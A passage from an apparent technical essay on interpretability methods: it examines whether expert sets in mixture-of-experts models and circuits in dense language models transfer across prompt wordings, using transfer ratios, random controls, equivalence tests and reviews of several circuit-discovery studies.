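| Topic | "47 apples + 25 apples = ?" | large |
| Language | the original instruction in German | large |
| Task | "Answer with one number: 47 − 25" | small |

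Prompt B differs from prompt A in having a story, a topic and more words, so if S_A fails there, the researchers will not know which change was responsible. Prompts that change one thing at a time can narrow down the cause. "47 apples + 25 apples = ?" adds the topic without the story, and "What do you get if you add 47 and 25?" replaces the plus sign with a sentence.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are subgraphs of a model's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. They wrote 32 variants for four tasks and compared variants that differed in complexity, syntax or subject matter. One task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Its variants include a version with three people, one in the passive voice and one with single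 letters in place of names. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and another 200 for testing it. The researchers left out models that could not do a task reliably.

Before trying new prompts, researchers can check whether the set of components is stable on prompt A. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search for a circuit on many random subsamples of the data and identifies the components whose selection provably would not change under slight edits to the dataset. The paper argues that a circuit that changes under such edits cannot be expected to transfer. That seems right, but in a single-prompt design a stable circuit may still fail to transfer, because subsampling the items, like splitting them, leaves the wording of prompt A unchanged.

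### What the random and native sets are for

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they compare a new drug with an established one. If the two do equally well, both may have worked, or the trial may have been unable to detect any drug's effect. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* describes the usual solution, which is to add a placebo group where this is ethical. In a transfer test, the frozen set corresponds to the new drug, the native set to the established one, and the random sets to the placebo.

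The comparison with trials also implies that the native set must do clearly more damage than random sets before anyone can interpret the frozen set's result. In *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, the established drug must likewise beat the placebo by more than the margin that researchers allow between the two drugs. If ablating S_B had lowered the score by 7 points and ablating random sets had lowered it by 5, prompt B would have been useless as a test of S_A. The model might be redundant enough under that wording to do without any 48 experts, or the selection method might not work there.

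The native set, S_B, should have the same number of experts per layer as the frozen set, S_A, and be chosen by the same rule. It should also be chosen and tested on different items, because reusing items could inflate its measured effect and make S_A look worse by comparison. Routing frequency is a poor guide to importance, so ablating some other set of 48 experts might do far more damage on prompt B than ablating S_B. If so, S_A matching S_B would be only weak evidence of transfer.

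The number of random sets needed depends on the claim. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the comparison into a formal test in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They removed a published circuit from a model, then removed 100 random circuits one at a time, and counted how often the published circuit did more damage. It must do more damage in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons for them to conclude with 95% confidence that it outdoes at least 90% of random circuits. Ten random sets, roughly the number that Salomone and colleagues used, are too few for such a claim, because a set that outdoes exactly 90% of random sets would still outdo all ten about 35% of the time. It would have to outdo 29 out of 29 to bring that probability below 5%.

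The result also depends on where the random circuits come from. Shi and colleagues tested four circuits that earlier researchers had found in small models. Ablating each one did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, including the published circuit, this was true of only three of the four. The choice hardly matters for S_A, because a random set of two experts per layer shares only 1.5 experts with it on average, but it would matter for a set that contained half of the model.

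Another weakness of random sets is that the model barely uses most of their experts. Bandarkar and colleagues controlled for this in their fact-recall study. Besides ablating random experts, they ablated the experts identified for one question while asking the model a different one. Heavy damage in that condition would have meant that the experts serve such questions in general rather than one particular fact. A transfer test could use the same control by ablating, on prompt B, a set that the same method found for another task.

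### The transfer ratio

The results for prompt B are as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy on addition | Loss | Loss beyond random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 88% | | |
| Random sets ablated | 83% | 5 points | 0 points |
| Frozen set S_A ablated | 80% | 8 points | 3 points |
| Native set S_B ablated | 42% | 46 points | 41 points |

Let $D_B(S)$ be the accuracy lost on prompt B when researchers ablate the set $S$. The transfer ratio is the frozen set's effect divided by the native set's effect, after subtracting the random control from each:

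$$R_{A \to B} = \frac{D_B(S_A) - D_B(\text{random})}{D_B(S_B) - D_B(\text{random})} = \frac{8 - 5}{46 - 5} \approx 0.07$$

A ratio of 1 means that the frozen set does as much damage on the new prompt as the native set, which was found on that prompt. A ratio of 0 means that it does the same damage as random sets. The ratio is negative if the frozen set does less damage than random sets. It is above 1 if the frozen set does more damage than the native set, which would suggest that prompt A is a better place to look for addition experts than prompt B. Here S_A has 7% of the effect of S_B.

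The ratio compares the effect of S_A on prompt B with the native set's effect on that prompt, rather than with the effect of S_A on prompt A, because ablation disrupts some prompts more easily than others. On prompt A, S_A lowered performance by 45 points more than random sets did, so comparing with prompt A happens to give the same ratio here (3/45, or 0.07). But suppose that on some prompt C, the strongest available set lowered performance by only 4 points more than random sets did, and S_A by 3. Comparing with prompt A would again give 0.07, which suggests almost no transfer, even though S_A had three quarters of the strongest set's effect on prompt C.

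Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used a similar measure for circuits. They measured faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole model's behaviour when the rest of the model receives misleading input. They ran one task's circuit on a second task and divided its faithfulness there by that of the second task's own circuit. The zero point of their scale is the model with every connection corrupted, which serves the same purpose as the random sets. The main difference is that they disable everything outside the circuit, while an ablation study disables only the set being tested. Statisticians have studied such ratios for longer, to compare drugs. Hsieh and Lu (2020), in *The generalized inference on the ratio of mean differences*, discuss tests of whether a new treatment retains a required fraction of an established treatment's effect.

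The transfer ratio is unstable when its denominator, the native effect beyond the random control, is small. If that effect is 2 points, a chance difference of 3 points in the numerator would change the ratio by 1.5. Rai and colleagues excluded one variant for one model because disabling the whole circuit barely changed the score, so repeated estimates of faithfulness could differ by about 122 percentage points. Researchers should likewise report that such a prompt could not test the set, without giving a ratio.

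### Why shared experts do not settle the matter

S_A and S_B have 12 of their 48 experts in common. If the researchers had drawn both sets at random, each of the two experts chosen in a layer would have had a 2 in 64 chance of being in the other set, so they would expect

$$24 \times 2 \times \frac{2}{64} = 1.5$$

shared experts. Twelve is eight times as many and far too many for a coincidence. A study that compared only the lists might conclude that the model uses partly the same machinery for addition on both prompts, and yet S_A has almost no effect on prompt B. The 12 shared experts may be ones that the model can spare, or they may matter only in combination with the 36 that S_A lacks.

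Hanna and colleagues found that overlap and transfer can diverge in this way. Across pairs of tasks in GPT-2 small, the share of components that two circuits had in common correlated strongly (0.86) with how well one circuit did on the other's task. But overlap was informative mainly when circuits shared almost all or almost none of their components, and was a poor guide in between. For example, the circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a word's category had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by those in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict such a difference.

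If researchers report overlap, chance is too low a standard. They should also measure how much two sets from the *same* prompt overlap, which they can do by splitting the items in half and choosing a set from each half. Rai and colleagues give both figures for circuits containing 5% of a model's connections. By the measure used here, the overlap was 0.58 between two circuits from separate halves of one variant and 0.026 between two random selections. For S_A and S_B, it is 12 divided by 84, or 0.14. Whether that is low depends on how much sets chosen from two halves of prompt A's items would overlap.

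### From an estimate to a bound

The 3 points that S_A costs beyond the random control are an estimate from a limited number of items. The accuracy of the intact model cancels out, which leaves the difference between 83% and 80%. With 200 items per condition, and a separate sample for each condition, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83 \times 0.17}{200} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{200}} \approx 0.039$$

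or 3.9 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate and runs from about −5 to +11 points. If we treat the native effect of 41 points as exact, 11 points are about a quarter of it. So the data are compatible with no transfer at all, but not with a transferred effect much above a quarter of the native one.

A conventional significance test would show only that the 3 points do not differ significantly from zero, which does not establish that S_A has no effect on prompt B. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect one of the most widespread misinterpretations in the scientific literature. A result can be non-significant because the effect is negligible or because the experiment was too small to detect it. With 20 items per condition, the interval for S_A would run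 from −21 to +27 points, so the result would also be non-significant, but the transferred effect could be two thirds as large as the native one.

Equivalence testing can separate the two cases. The researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter, then assume that the true effect is at least that large and test whether the data contradict the assumption. The standard version, which *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains for psychologists, runs one test against an upper bound and another against a lower bound. A transfer test needs only the upper bound, because S_A would also fail to transfer if it did less damage than random sets.

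Suppose the researchers decided in advance that anything below a quarter of the native effect of 41 points, or 10.25 points, counts as a failed transfer. The estimate of 3 points is 7.25 points, or 1.87 standard errors, below this bound. If the true effect were 10.25 points, an estimate this low would occur only about 3% of the time, so the researchers can reject that possibility at the usual 5% level. They could also check whether the 90% interval, here −3 to +9 points, ends below the bound. This gives the same decision because a 90% interval leaves 5% beyond each end, which matches a one-sided test at the 5% level. If they had chosen a fifth of the native effect as their bound, the probability would have been about 9% and the result inconclusive.

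Running both kinds of test gives four possible outcomes, which Lakens describes in general terms. Applied to prompt B, with a bound of a quarter, they look like this:

| Effect beyond random sets | Items per condition | Distinguishable from zero? | Demonstrably below a quarter of the native effect? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 200 | no | yes | failed transfer |
| 3 points | 20 | no | no | undecided |
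| 3 points | 2,000 | yes | yes | a real effect, but too small to count |
| 25 points | 200 | yes | no | partial transfer |

Tomek and colleagues suggest deriving the bound from what the effect would have to explain, since no formula determines it. In their example, a drug halves the force of a muscle, and researchers ask whether increased acidity is the cause. Earlier work suggests that acidity would have to change by about 0.3 pH units to halve the force, so they treat a change under 0.1 as too small to be a sufficient explanation. In a transfer test, researchers can derive the bound from the native effect, which shows how much damage the right set would do. For a claim of success, there is a precedent in drug trials, where a common rule requires a new drug to keep at least half of the established drug's effect. A researcher could use two thresholds, counting a ratio demonstrably above one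 half as success, a ratio demonstrably below one quarter as failure, and anything else as partial or undecided.

Two earlier methods for circuits instead presume success unless the data show a failure. A test by Shi and colleagues, which they also call an equivalence test, assumes that a circuit performs about as well as the whole model, and the circuit passes unless the data contradict this. A circuit is therefore more likely to pass when there are few data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their test misses a real difference. Rai and colleagues count a transfer as failed only if the frozen circuit falls short of the native one by more than a noise floor. To find this floor, they resampled the 200 test prompts twice, took the difference between the two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness, repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile. The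 median floor was 5.6 percentage points, but the highest was 21.9, so in that case a frozen circuit could fall 20 points short of the native one and still count as having transferred.

Their rule makes sense for showing that failures exist, because it resolves doubtful cases in favour of transfer. But under this rule, "failure" can mean something much milder than a ratio near zero. In a task about which object is in which box, one transferred circuit reproduced 92% of the model's behaviour and the native one 98%. The shortfall exceeded the floor of 5.3 points by a fraction of a point, so the transfer counted as a failure. Readers who compare failure rates between studies need to know whether a failed set fell short of the native set or did no better than a random one.

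The bound of a quarter for S_A ignores the error in the native effect, which is itself uncertain by about 9 points in either direction. To include that error without dividing by an uncertain number, researchers can test a difference. If $a_{\text{random}}$, $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the accuracies on prompt B with the random sets, S_A and S_B ablated, the transfer ratio is below $r$ exactly when

$$(a_{\text{random}} - a_A) - r\,(a_{\text{random}} - a_B) < 0$$

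provided that the native set does more damage than the random ones. Solving for the values of $r$ that the data don't rule out gives a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.24. The upper end hardly moves, because the accuracy with random sets appears in both brackets and part of its error cancels. In practice, researchers would run the same 200 items in every condition and resample whole items, which takes account of the pairing and usually gives a narrower interval.

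Tighter bounds require more items. If S_A truly did no more damage than random sets, the researchers would need about 170 items per condition for an 80% chance of showing that its effect is below a quarter of the native one, and more than 1,000 to show that it is below a tenth.

### How many prompts?

However many items the researchers use, the result so far concerns prompt B. To say how often S_A works across the population they named, they need to test it on a number of randomly drawn prompts. Suppose that it works on a share $p$ of all prompts in the population, where "works" might mean a transfer ratio of at least one half. The probability that it works on all of $k$ independently drawn prompts is $p^k$. If $p$ is so low that this probability is under 5%, the researchers can reject that value of $p$ after seeing $k$ successes. The lowest share they can't reject is

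$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/k}$$

The same reasoning applies to a set that fails every time. If it fails on all $k$ prompts tested, the true share of prompts on which it works could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/k}$. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives this formula for small clinical trials, where it bounds the rate of a side effect that none of the $k$ patients suffered.

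| Prompts tested | Works on all: it works on at least | Fails on all: it works on at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 20 | 86% | 14% |

Whether the set succeeds or fails on one new prompt shows very little about the population of prompts. S_A failed on prompt B, which disproves the claim that it works on every wording, but it might still work on up to 95% of them. Twenty successes in a row are enough to claim that the set works on most prompts, and 59 are needed to claim that it works on at least 95% of them. One failure in 10 prompts reduces the lower bound on the success rate from 74% to 61%, and one failure in 20 reduces it from 86% to 78%.

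Like the variance formula for averages over prompts, these bounds assume independent random draws. They apply to the population as a whole, not to each kind of prompt within it. If researchers draw five prompts from each of four axes and the set works on all 20, the lower bound on its success rate is 86% for the mixture but only 55% for any one axis, such as language.

Researchers must trade off the number of prompts against the number of items on each. Many prompts with a few items each give the most precise estimate of the average effect over all wordings. But to count the prompts on which a set works, researchers must classify each prompt, and with ten items per condition they would misclassify many. Running 20 prompts with 200 items each on the intact model, the frozen set, the native set and ten random sets takes 52,000 short runs, plus the search for 20 native sets. Researchers should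 publish the ratio for every prompt, because an average of 0.5 could mean that the set has half the native effect on every prompt, or the full effect on ten prompts and none on the other ten.

Prompt A does not count towards $k$, because the researchers used it to choose S_A. A study that uses only the discovery prompt therefore has no prompts for this calculation, and its lower bound is zero.

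## How far do circuits found on one wording hold on another?

Researchers have run transfer tests on circuits in dense models, the conventional kind in which every component processes every token. The usual way to find a circuit resembles the single-prompt design in that both compare two versions of one sentence.

### Finding a circuit from pairs of prompts

Researchers treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its feed-forward layers and its attention heads, which move information between tokens. An edge connects two nodes if the later one takes the earlier one's output as input. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has 32,491 edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million.

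The standard example is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

1. Researchers write a corrupted prompt of the same length that lacks the deciding clue. They replace the second "John" with a third name, such as "Paul", so that nothing indicates whether Mary or John gets the drink.
2. They run the model on both prompts and record what passes along each edge. They also measure the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".
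3. They run the clean prompt again, but give one edge the value it had on the corrupted prompt, and note how far the logit difference falls. Testing a million edges one by one takes too long, so most studies estimate all the scores together from gradients.
4. They average each edge's score over hundreds of such pairs and keep the edges with the highest scores, often the top 5%.
5. They check the result by running the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value.

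If $m$ is the average logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $G$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the value when every edge is corrupted. Suppose the whole model reaches 3.5, the fully corrupted model 0.1 and the circuit 2.8. The faithfulness is then 2.7 divided by 3.4, or 0.79. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, and fall below 0 if it does worse than the corrupted model.

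Comparing against the corrupted prompt cancels effects that the two versions share, as the copying task does in the addition example, but it doesn't cancel effects that come from an interaction with the sentence pattern.

### A circuit that outperformed its model

In 2023 Kevin Wang and four co-authors published a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They explained it as a simple algorithm that finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice and outputs the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, so that both names occur twice, and in a further version added "Mary sat on a bench". They measured the logit difference on 200 prompts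 of each kind:

| Prompt | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary mentioned twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary mentioned three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse as the mentions of Mary increased, though even at a logit difference of 2.12 it prefers "Mary" to "John" about 89% of the time. The circuit's performance hardly dropped. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way they tested the circuit. To run it alone, they replaced the activity on all other paths with an average. This cut every path from the input to the heads that detect repeated names, except the one from the second "John". Those heads could therefore detect only that John was repeated, so the circuit suppressed his name every time. In the intact model, one of the heads involved divides its attention between the second "John" and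 the second "Mary".

The circuit thus gave the right answer on the new prompts without reproducing what the model does there. When the researchers searched for new circuits on the altered prompts, they found all the old circuit's components again, with 92% and 85% of the edges overlapping. However, the published explanation of what those components do did not carry over.

Overshooting of this kind affects the count of successful transfers because Rai and colleagues count only shortfalls as failures, so a circuit with a faithfulness of 2.59 would pass. Their tables contain similar cases. For example, in a task about the contents of boxes, a circuit found on prompts with eight boxes had a faithfulness of 1.98 on prompts with two, where the native circuit had 1.11.

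### How often circuits transfer between variants

Rai and colleagues built their 32 variants by changing a basic version of each of four tasks along up to three axes:

| Task | Complexity | Syntax | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | three people, or an extra sentence | names in another order, or passive voice | "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names |
| Which object is in which box | 2 to 8 boxes | question about the first to the eighth box, or full stops instead of commas | boxes named by colour instead of letter |
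| Addition | three numbers instead of two | three ways of asking in words | words instead of "10 + 50 =" |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | patterns of two, three or four items | none | none |

They compared two variants only if they differed along a single axis. They also excluded models from tasks they could not do (GPT-2 small, for example, got none of the additions right), which left 136 pairs across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each pair, they tested each variant's circuit on the other variant's test prompts.

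| Task | Pairs | Both directions transfer | One direction transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Boxes | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequences | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transfer both ways. When each direction is counted separately, 172 of the 272 transfers (63%) showed no shortfall beyond the noise. Three quarters of the pairs come from the box task, and these pairs are not independent, because the circuit for each box position appears in seven of them.

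The counts also don't show how much faithfulness a circuit lost when it failed to transfer. Dividing the transferred circuit's faithfulness by the native circuit's gives a figure comparable to the transfer ratio. In the seven pairs where neither direction transfers, which Rai and colleagues regard as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, this figure ranges from 0.42 to 0.94, with a median of 0.82. The lowest across all 272 transfers is 0.29, so none would count as failed by the standard used for S_A, which required a ratio demonstrably below one quarter.

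Circuits from a different task usually do much worse than circuits from another variant of the same task. When the researchers tested circuits for one task on another, faithfulness ranged from −0.47 to 0.55, and 13 of the 20 scores were below 0.30.

Replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y" made the transfer fail in both directions in all three models, with ratios between 0.67 and 0.90. In GPT-2 small, the researchers repeated this test with the slower method that ablates each edge directly. The name circuit scored 0.62 on letters, compared with 0.90 for the native circuit, and the letter circuit scored 0.65 on names, compared with 0.94 for the native one. The gradient approximation is therefore unlikely to have caused the failure.

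The results for addition are the most relevant to prompts A and B, and they are encouraging. In Llama, the circuit found on sums such as "10 + 50 =" had a faithfulness of 1.00 on "What is the addition of 20 and 40?", slightly above the native circuit's 0.97. In the other direction, the transferred circuit scored 0.90 and the native circuit 0.93. The two addition pairs in the one-way column fell short by about 3 points at most, which counts as a failure only because the noise in this task is so small. But the prompts were short questions with single-token answers, and none was a word problem.

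Most of the 136 pairs aren't rewordings in the ordinary sense. For example, asking about the eighth box instead of the first, or adding more boxes, keeps the same sentence pattern. Only about 15 pairs change just the order of the names, the grammatical voice, the punctuation or the way of asking for a sum. None of these pairs failed in both directions. The lowest ratio among their 30 transfers was 0.48, in Qwen, for a circuit found on box lists with full stops and tested on lists with commas.

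### What one-way transfer may mean

The prompts about eight boxes show the asymmetry most clearly. The list stays the same in form, and only the position of the box in question changes. These are the scores for Qwen:

| Box in question | Its circuit tested on box 8 (native: 0.93) | Box-8 circuit tested on it | Native circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
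| 3 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The circuit for the last box, box 8, works on almost all the boxes, while most of the other circuits do badly on box 8. Rai and colleagues offer two explanations. The box-8 circuit may include everything the model needs for box 1 and something more. Or the two mechanisms may be distinct but share enough parts for the box-8 circuit to work on box 1, though not the reverse. They cite Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, who found three interacting mechanisms in tasks of this type, so it is plausible that the mechanism really differs between positions.

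A third explanation is that some circuits are poor. Qwen's circuit for three boxes has a faithfulness of 0.41 on its own test prompts. The circuits for the six other numbers of boxes score 0.82 to 1.55 on those prompts, so all six transfer to the three-box variant. The three-box circuit falls 26 to 62 points short on every other variant. All six pairs therefore count as one-way transfers, although a bad estimate of the three-box circuit would be enough to explain them. The equivalent in an expert study would be a native set S_B that does less damage on prompt B than S_A does.

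Pooling many wordings before searching for a circuit gives one that works on more prompts, but it can hide the presence of several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box prompts in equal parts and got a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The separate circuits for each task scored no higher on their own task (0.92 and 0.60) and almost nothing on the other (−0.17 and 0.12). Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both separate circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit and 2% to neither. High faithfulness on pooled prompts is therefore not evidence that the prompts share a mechanism.

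They suggest first grouping the prompts by how strongly each edge contributes on each prompt, then finding one circuit per group. In the seven pairs that fail in both directions, this grouping largely separated the two variants without using the variant labels. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts landed in a group dominated by their own variant, compared with about 50% for random grouping. For the other pairs, the circuits from these groups were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups, so the method detects large differences better than small ones.

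### When the circuits themselves look different

Many studies compare the edges of two circuits without testing one circuit on the other's prompts. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.45 for circuit pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways. Two circuits from separate halves of the same variant's prompts overlapped by only 0.58, so much of the difference between circuits may come from which prompts were sampled. The addition circuits for symbols and words transferred almost perfectly, but their overlap was 0.35.

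Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separate variation due to sampling from variation due to wording. To reduce the sampling variation, they developed a new way of scoring edges. The common gradient method weights every step between the corrupted and the clean prompt equally, even if an edge's value changes mostly in one step. The new method weights each step by how much the value changes there. In four models, circuits from repeated samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much with the new method as with the older one. Rai and colleagues used the older method, so some of the instability in their circuits may be avoidable.

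Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written in different templates (sentence patterns with slots for words). They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, choosing a later year, and subject-verb agreement (choosing a singular or plural verb to match a noun). In all three tasks, the circuits depended on the template. The dependence was strongest for agreement in GPT-2 small, where the templates formed two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

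They also tested how well a circuit found on one prompt works on another when only that circuit is active. The first prompt was "The senators like to watch television shows and", and the second was "The teachers the parent". Their circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared about 164 of them. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. With only that prompt's own circuit active, the lead was 7 points. With only the first prompt's circuit active, the wrong forms led by 22 points. On the first prompt, the second prompt's circuit did fairly well, giving the correct forms a lead of 26 points, compared with 34 for the first prompt's own circuit.

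From these results, Wu and colleagues conclude that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can word a task in unlimited ways, and that nobody can reliably predict how changing a task circuit will affect a model on unseen templates. They suggest that the agreement between circuits for known templates could serve as a rough measure of confidence in an intervention. They see the dependence on templates as a defect of current models, which use several algorithms when one would be enough. Franco and co-authors (2026) respond to similar findings by making the template-specific circuit their object of study.

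The warning about interventions is justified, but the claim that a complete circuit is out of reach goes further than the evidence. Low overlap does not prove that a circuit fails to transfer, as the addition circuits show, and the reversal comes from a single pair of prompts. If the templates fall into a few groups, a few circuits might cover most of them. The two prompts also differ in more than style. In the first, the noun that determines the verb is the second word, so attention has to carry its number across the sentence. In the second, that noun comes last, so its number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. Although both prompts test agreement, they may well be different tasks for the model.

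Wu and colleagues also examined whether sparse models, which are trained to use few connections, would merge the circuits for different templates. For a coding task about closing quotation marks, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a comparable dense one. Among the sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of connections fell, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may have reused the same few parts for everything.

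### Do stable circuits go with better generalization?

Circuits can also vary while the wording stays the same. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divides a task into subtasks and asks whether the same edges matter in each. Instead of choosing a subset of edges, he gives every edge $e$ a score,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\right]$$

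where $L$ measures performance on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model $M$ without that edge. To compare two subtasks, he ranks all edges by their scores in each and computes the correlation between the rankings. A model is $\varepsilon$-stable on a task if the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks exceeds $\varepsilon$ for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher has chosen to consider.

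Sun's first case study was addition in Gemma-2-2B. He varied the length of each of the two numbers from one to eight digits, giving 64 subtasks. At a correlation threshold of 0.6 for equivalence, the circuits formed roughly five families, including sums with equally long numbers, sums with the longer number first and sums with the longer number second. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 merged them all, so the subtasks share important edges. The order of the numbers makes no difference to a sum, but swapping the two lengths changed the model's accuracy by more than 20 points in some cases. Sun takes the separate families as a sign that the model has not fully learned that order doesn't matter.

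The second study used phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and logical expressions made of "True", "False" and operators such as "not". Brackets don't change the result of expressions whose only operator is "not", but the model used different circuits with and without them, and adding them lowered its accuracy by 40%. When expressions also contained "and", the circuits still differed but accuracy remained stable. Sun considers different circuits appropriate there because brackets can change the order of evaluation. Researchers therefore need prior knowledge of the task to judge whether instability is a fault, which makes instability hard to use as a predictor on its own.

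In a third study, asking two larger models to reason step by step made their circuits more stable on questions about sport and improved their accuracy. The subtasks were five random parts of one dataset, so the stability figure reflects how much circuits vary between samples, as Sun notes. All three results are correlations. Longer sums, for instance, are harder and contain more digits, which could change both the circuit and the accuracy without one causing the other. Sun also acknowledges that different edges may carry out the same algorithm.

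### The size of the effect, and the step to expert sets

The four studies measure different things, and only one of them has a criterion for failed transfer:

| Study | Models | What changes | What the study compares | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | GPT-2 small | repetitions of a name | circuit with whole model; shared edges | none |
| Rai and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | complexity, syntax, domain | transferred circuit with native circuit | shortfall beyond sampling noise |
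| Wu and colleagues | mainly GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M | sentence template | shared edges | none for transfer |
| Sun | four models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters | digits, operators, brackets | ranking of all edges | correlation of 0.6 for addition |

These results do not give a single figure for how much circuits typically depend on the prompt. The best evidence comes from Rai and colleagues, who ran transfer tests on many pairs. In their data, a circuit usually keeps most of its effect when only the wording changes, but often loses a substantial part when the content changes too. They wrote the variants themselves instead of drawing them at random from a defined population, so the 63% success rate does not apply to rewordings in general. Overlap results suggest a stronger dependence, especially in the smallest models, but do not show how much of it affects behaviour.

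These findings can only suggest what to expect for the 48 experts of S_A. In a dense model, every edge is available on every prompt, even if it contributes little, whereas the router in an MoE model can skip an expert when the wording changes. Researchers also choose edges by their estimated effect on the answer, but S_A was chosen only by routing frequency. Both differences suggest that expert sets might transfer less well than circuits.

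A faithfulness test also shows only that a circuit is sufficient, whereas an ablation tests whether the model needs the ablated components. A circuit could be faithful on a new prompt even if the model has another way to produce the same answer and would do just as well without the circuit.

Finally, these graphs usually treat a whole feed-forward layer as one node. In an MoE model, that node would contain all of the layer's experts, 64 in the invented example. An addition circuit could therefore have the same layers and connections on prompts A and B even if the router sent the tokens to entirely different experts.

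## Do expert sets carry over to new prompts, tasks and texts?

No published study appears to have chosen an expert set on one prompt and then ablated it on others, so nobody knows how often a set like S_A carries over. The closest evidence comes from studies that chose their experts on more material, from one question in a dozen languages to hundreds of reasoning traces.

### Experts for a single question

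Bandarkar and colleagues' fact-recall study came closest to using a single prompt. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages in which the model answered correctly. They compared more than 4,000 experts per model, so about 200 would have passed by chance at the usual 5% level. They therefore also required a minimum difference in weight and kept at most 25 experts per question. They excluded about 5% of all experts because these were among the most active on many questions and probably helped with question answering in general.

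Ablating the experts found for a different question turned far fewer correct answers into wrong ones than ablating the question's own experts:

| Experts ablated | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Found for the question asked | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The middle row amounts to a transfer test between questions, with each question's own experts as the native set. The transfer ratio (the frozen set's effect divided by the native set's, each measured in excess of a random set's effect) is 0.05 in GLM and 0.10 in Qwen3, so experts that matter for one fact hardly matter for another. The researchers aimed for low transfer because they wanted experts specific to a fact, and their procedure favoured it by excluding busy experts. When they relaxed that exclusion, ablation did more damage to answers on both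 the target question and other questions. The low ratios therefore don't show that different facts depend on entirely different experts.

The study provides less evidence about transfer to new wording. The researchers tested each set in the same languages they used to choose it, so 48.0% is the effect on the discovery prompts. Choosing the experts from 20 languages and ablating them in another 11 would test transfer. Even on the discovery prompts, the damage was uneven. After the ablation, GLM failed in every language on only 69 of 381 questions, and Qwen3 on 38 of 325. The models still answered the other questions correctly in at least one language.

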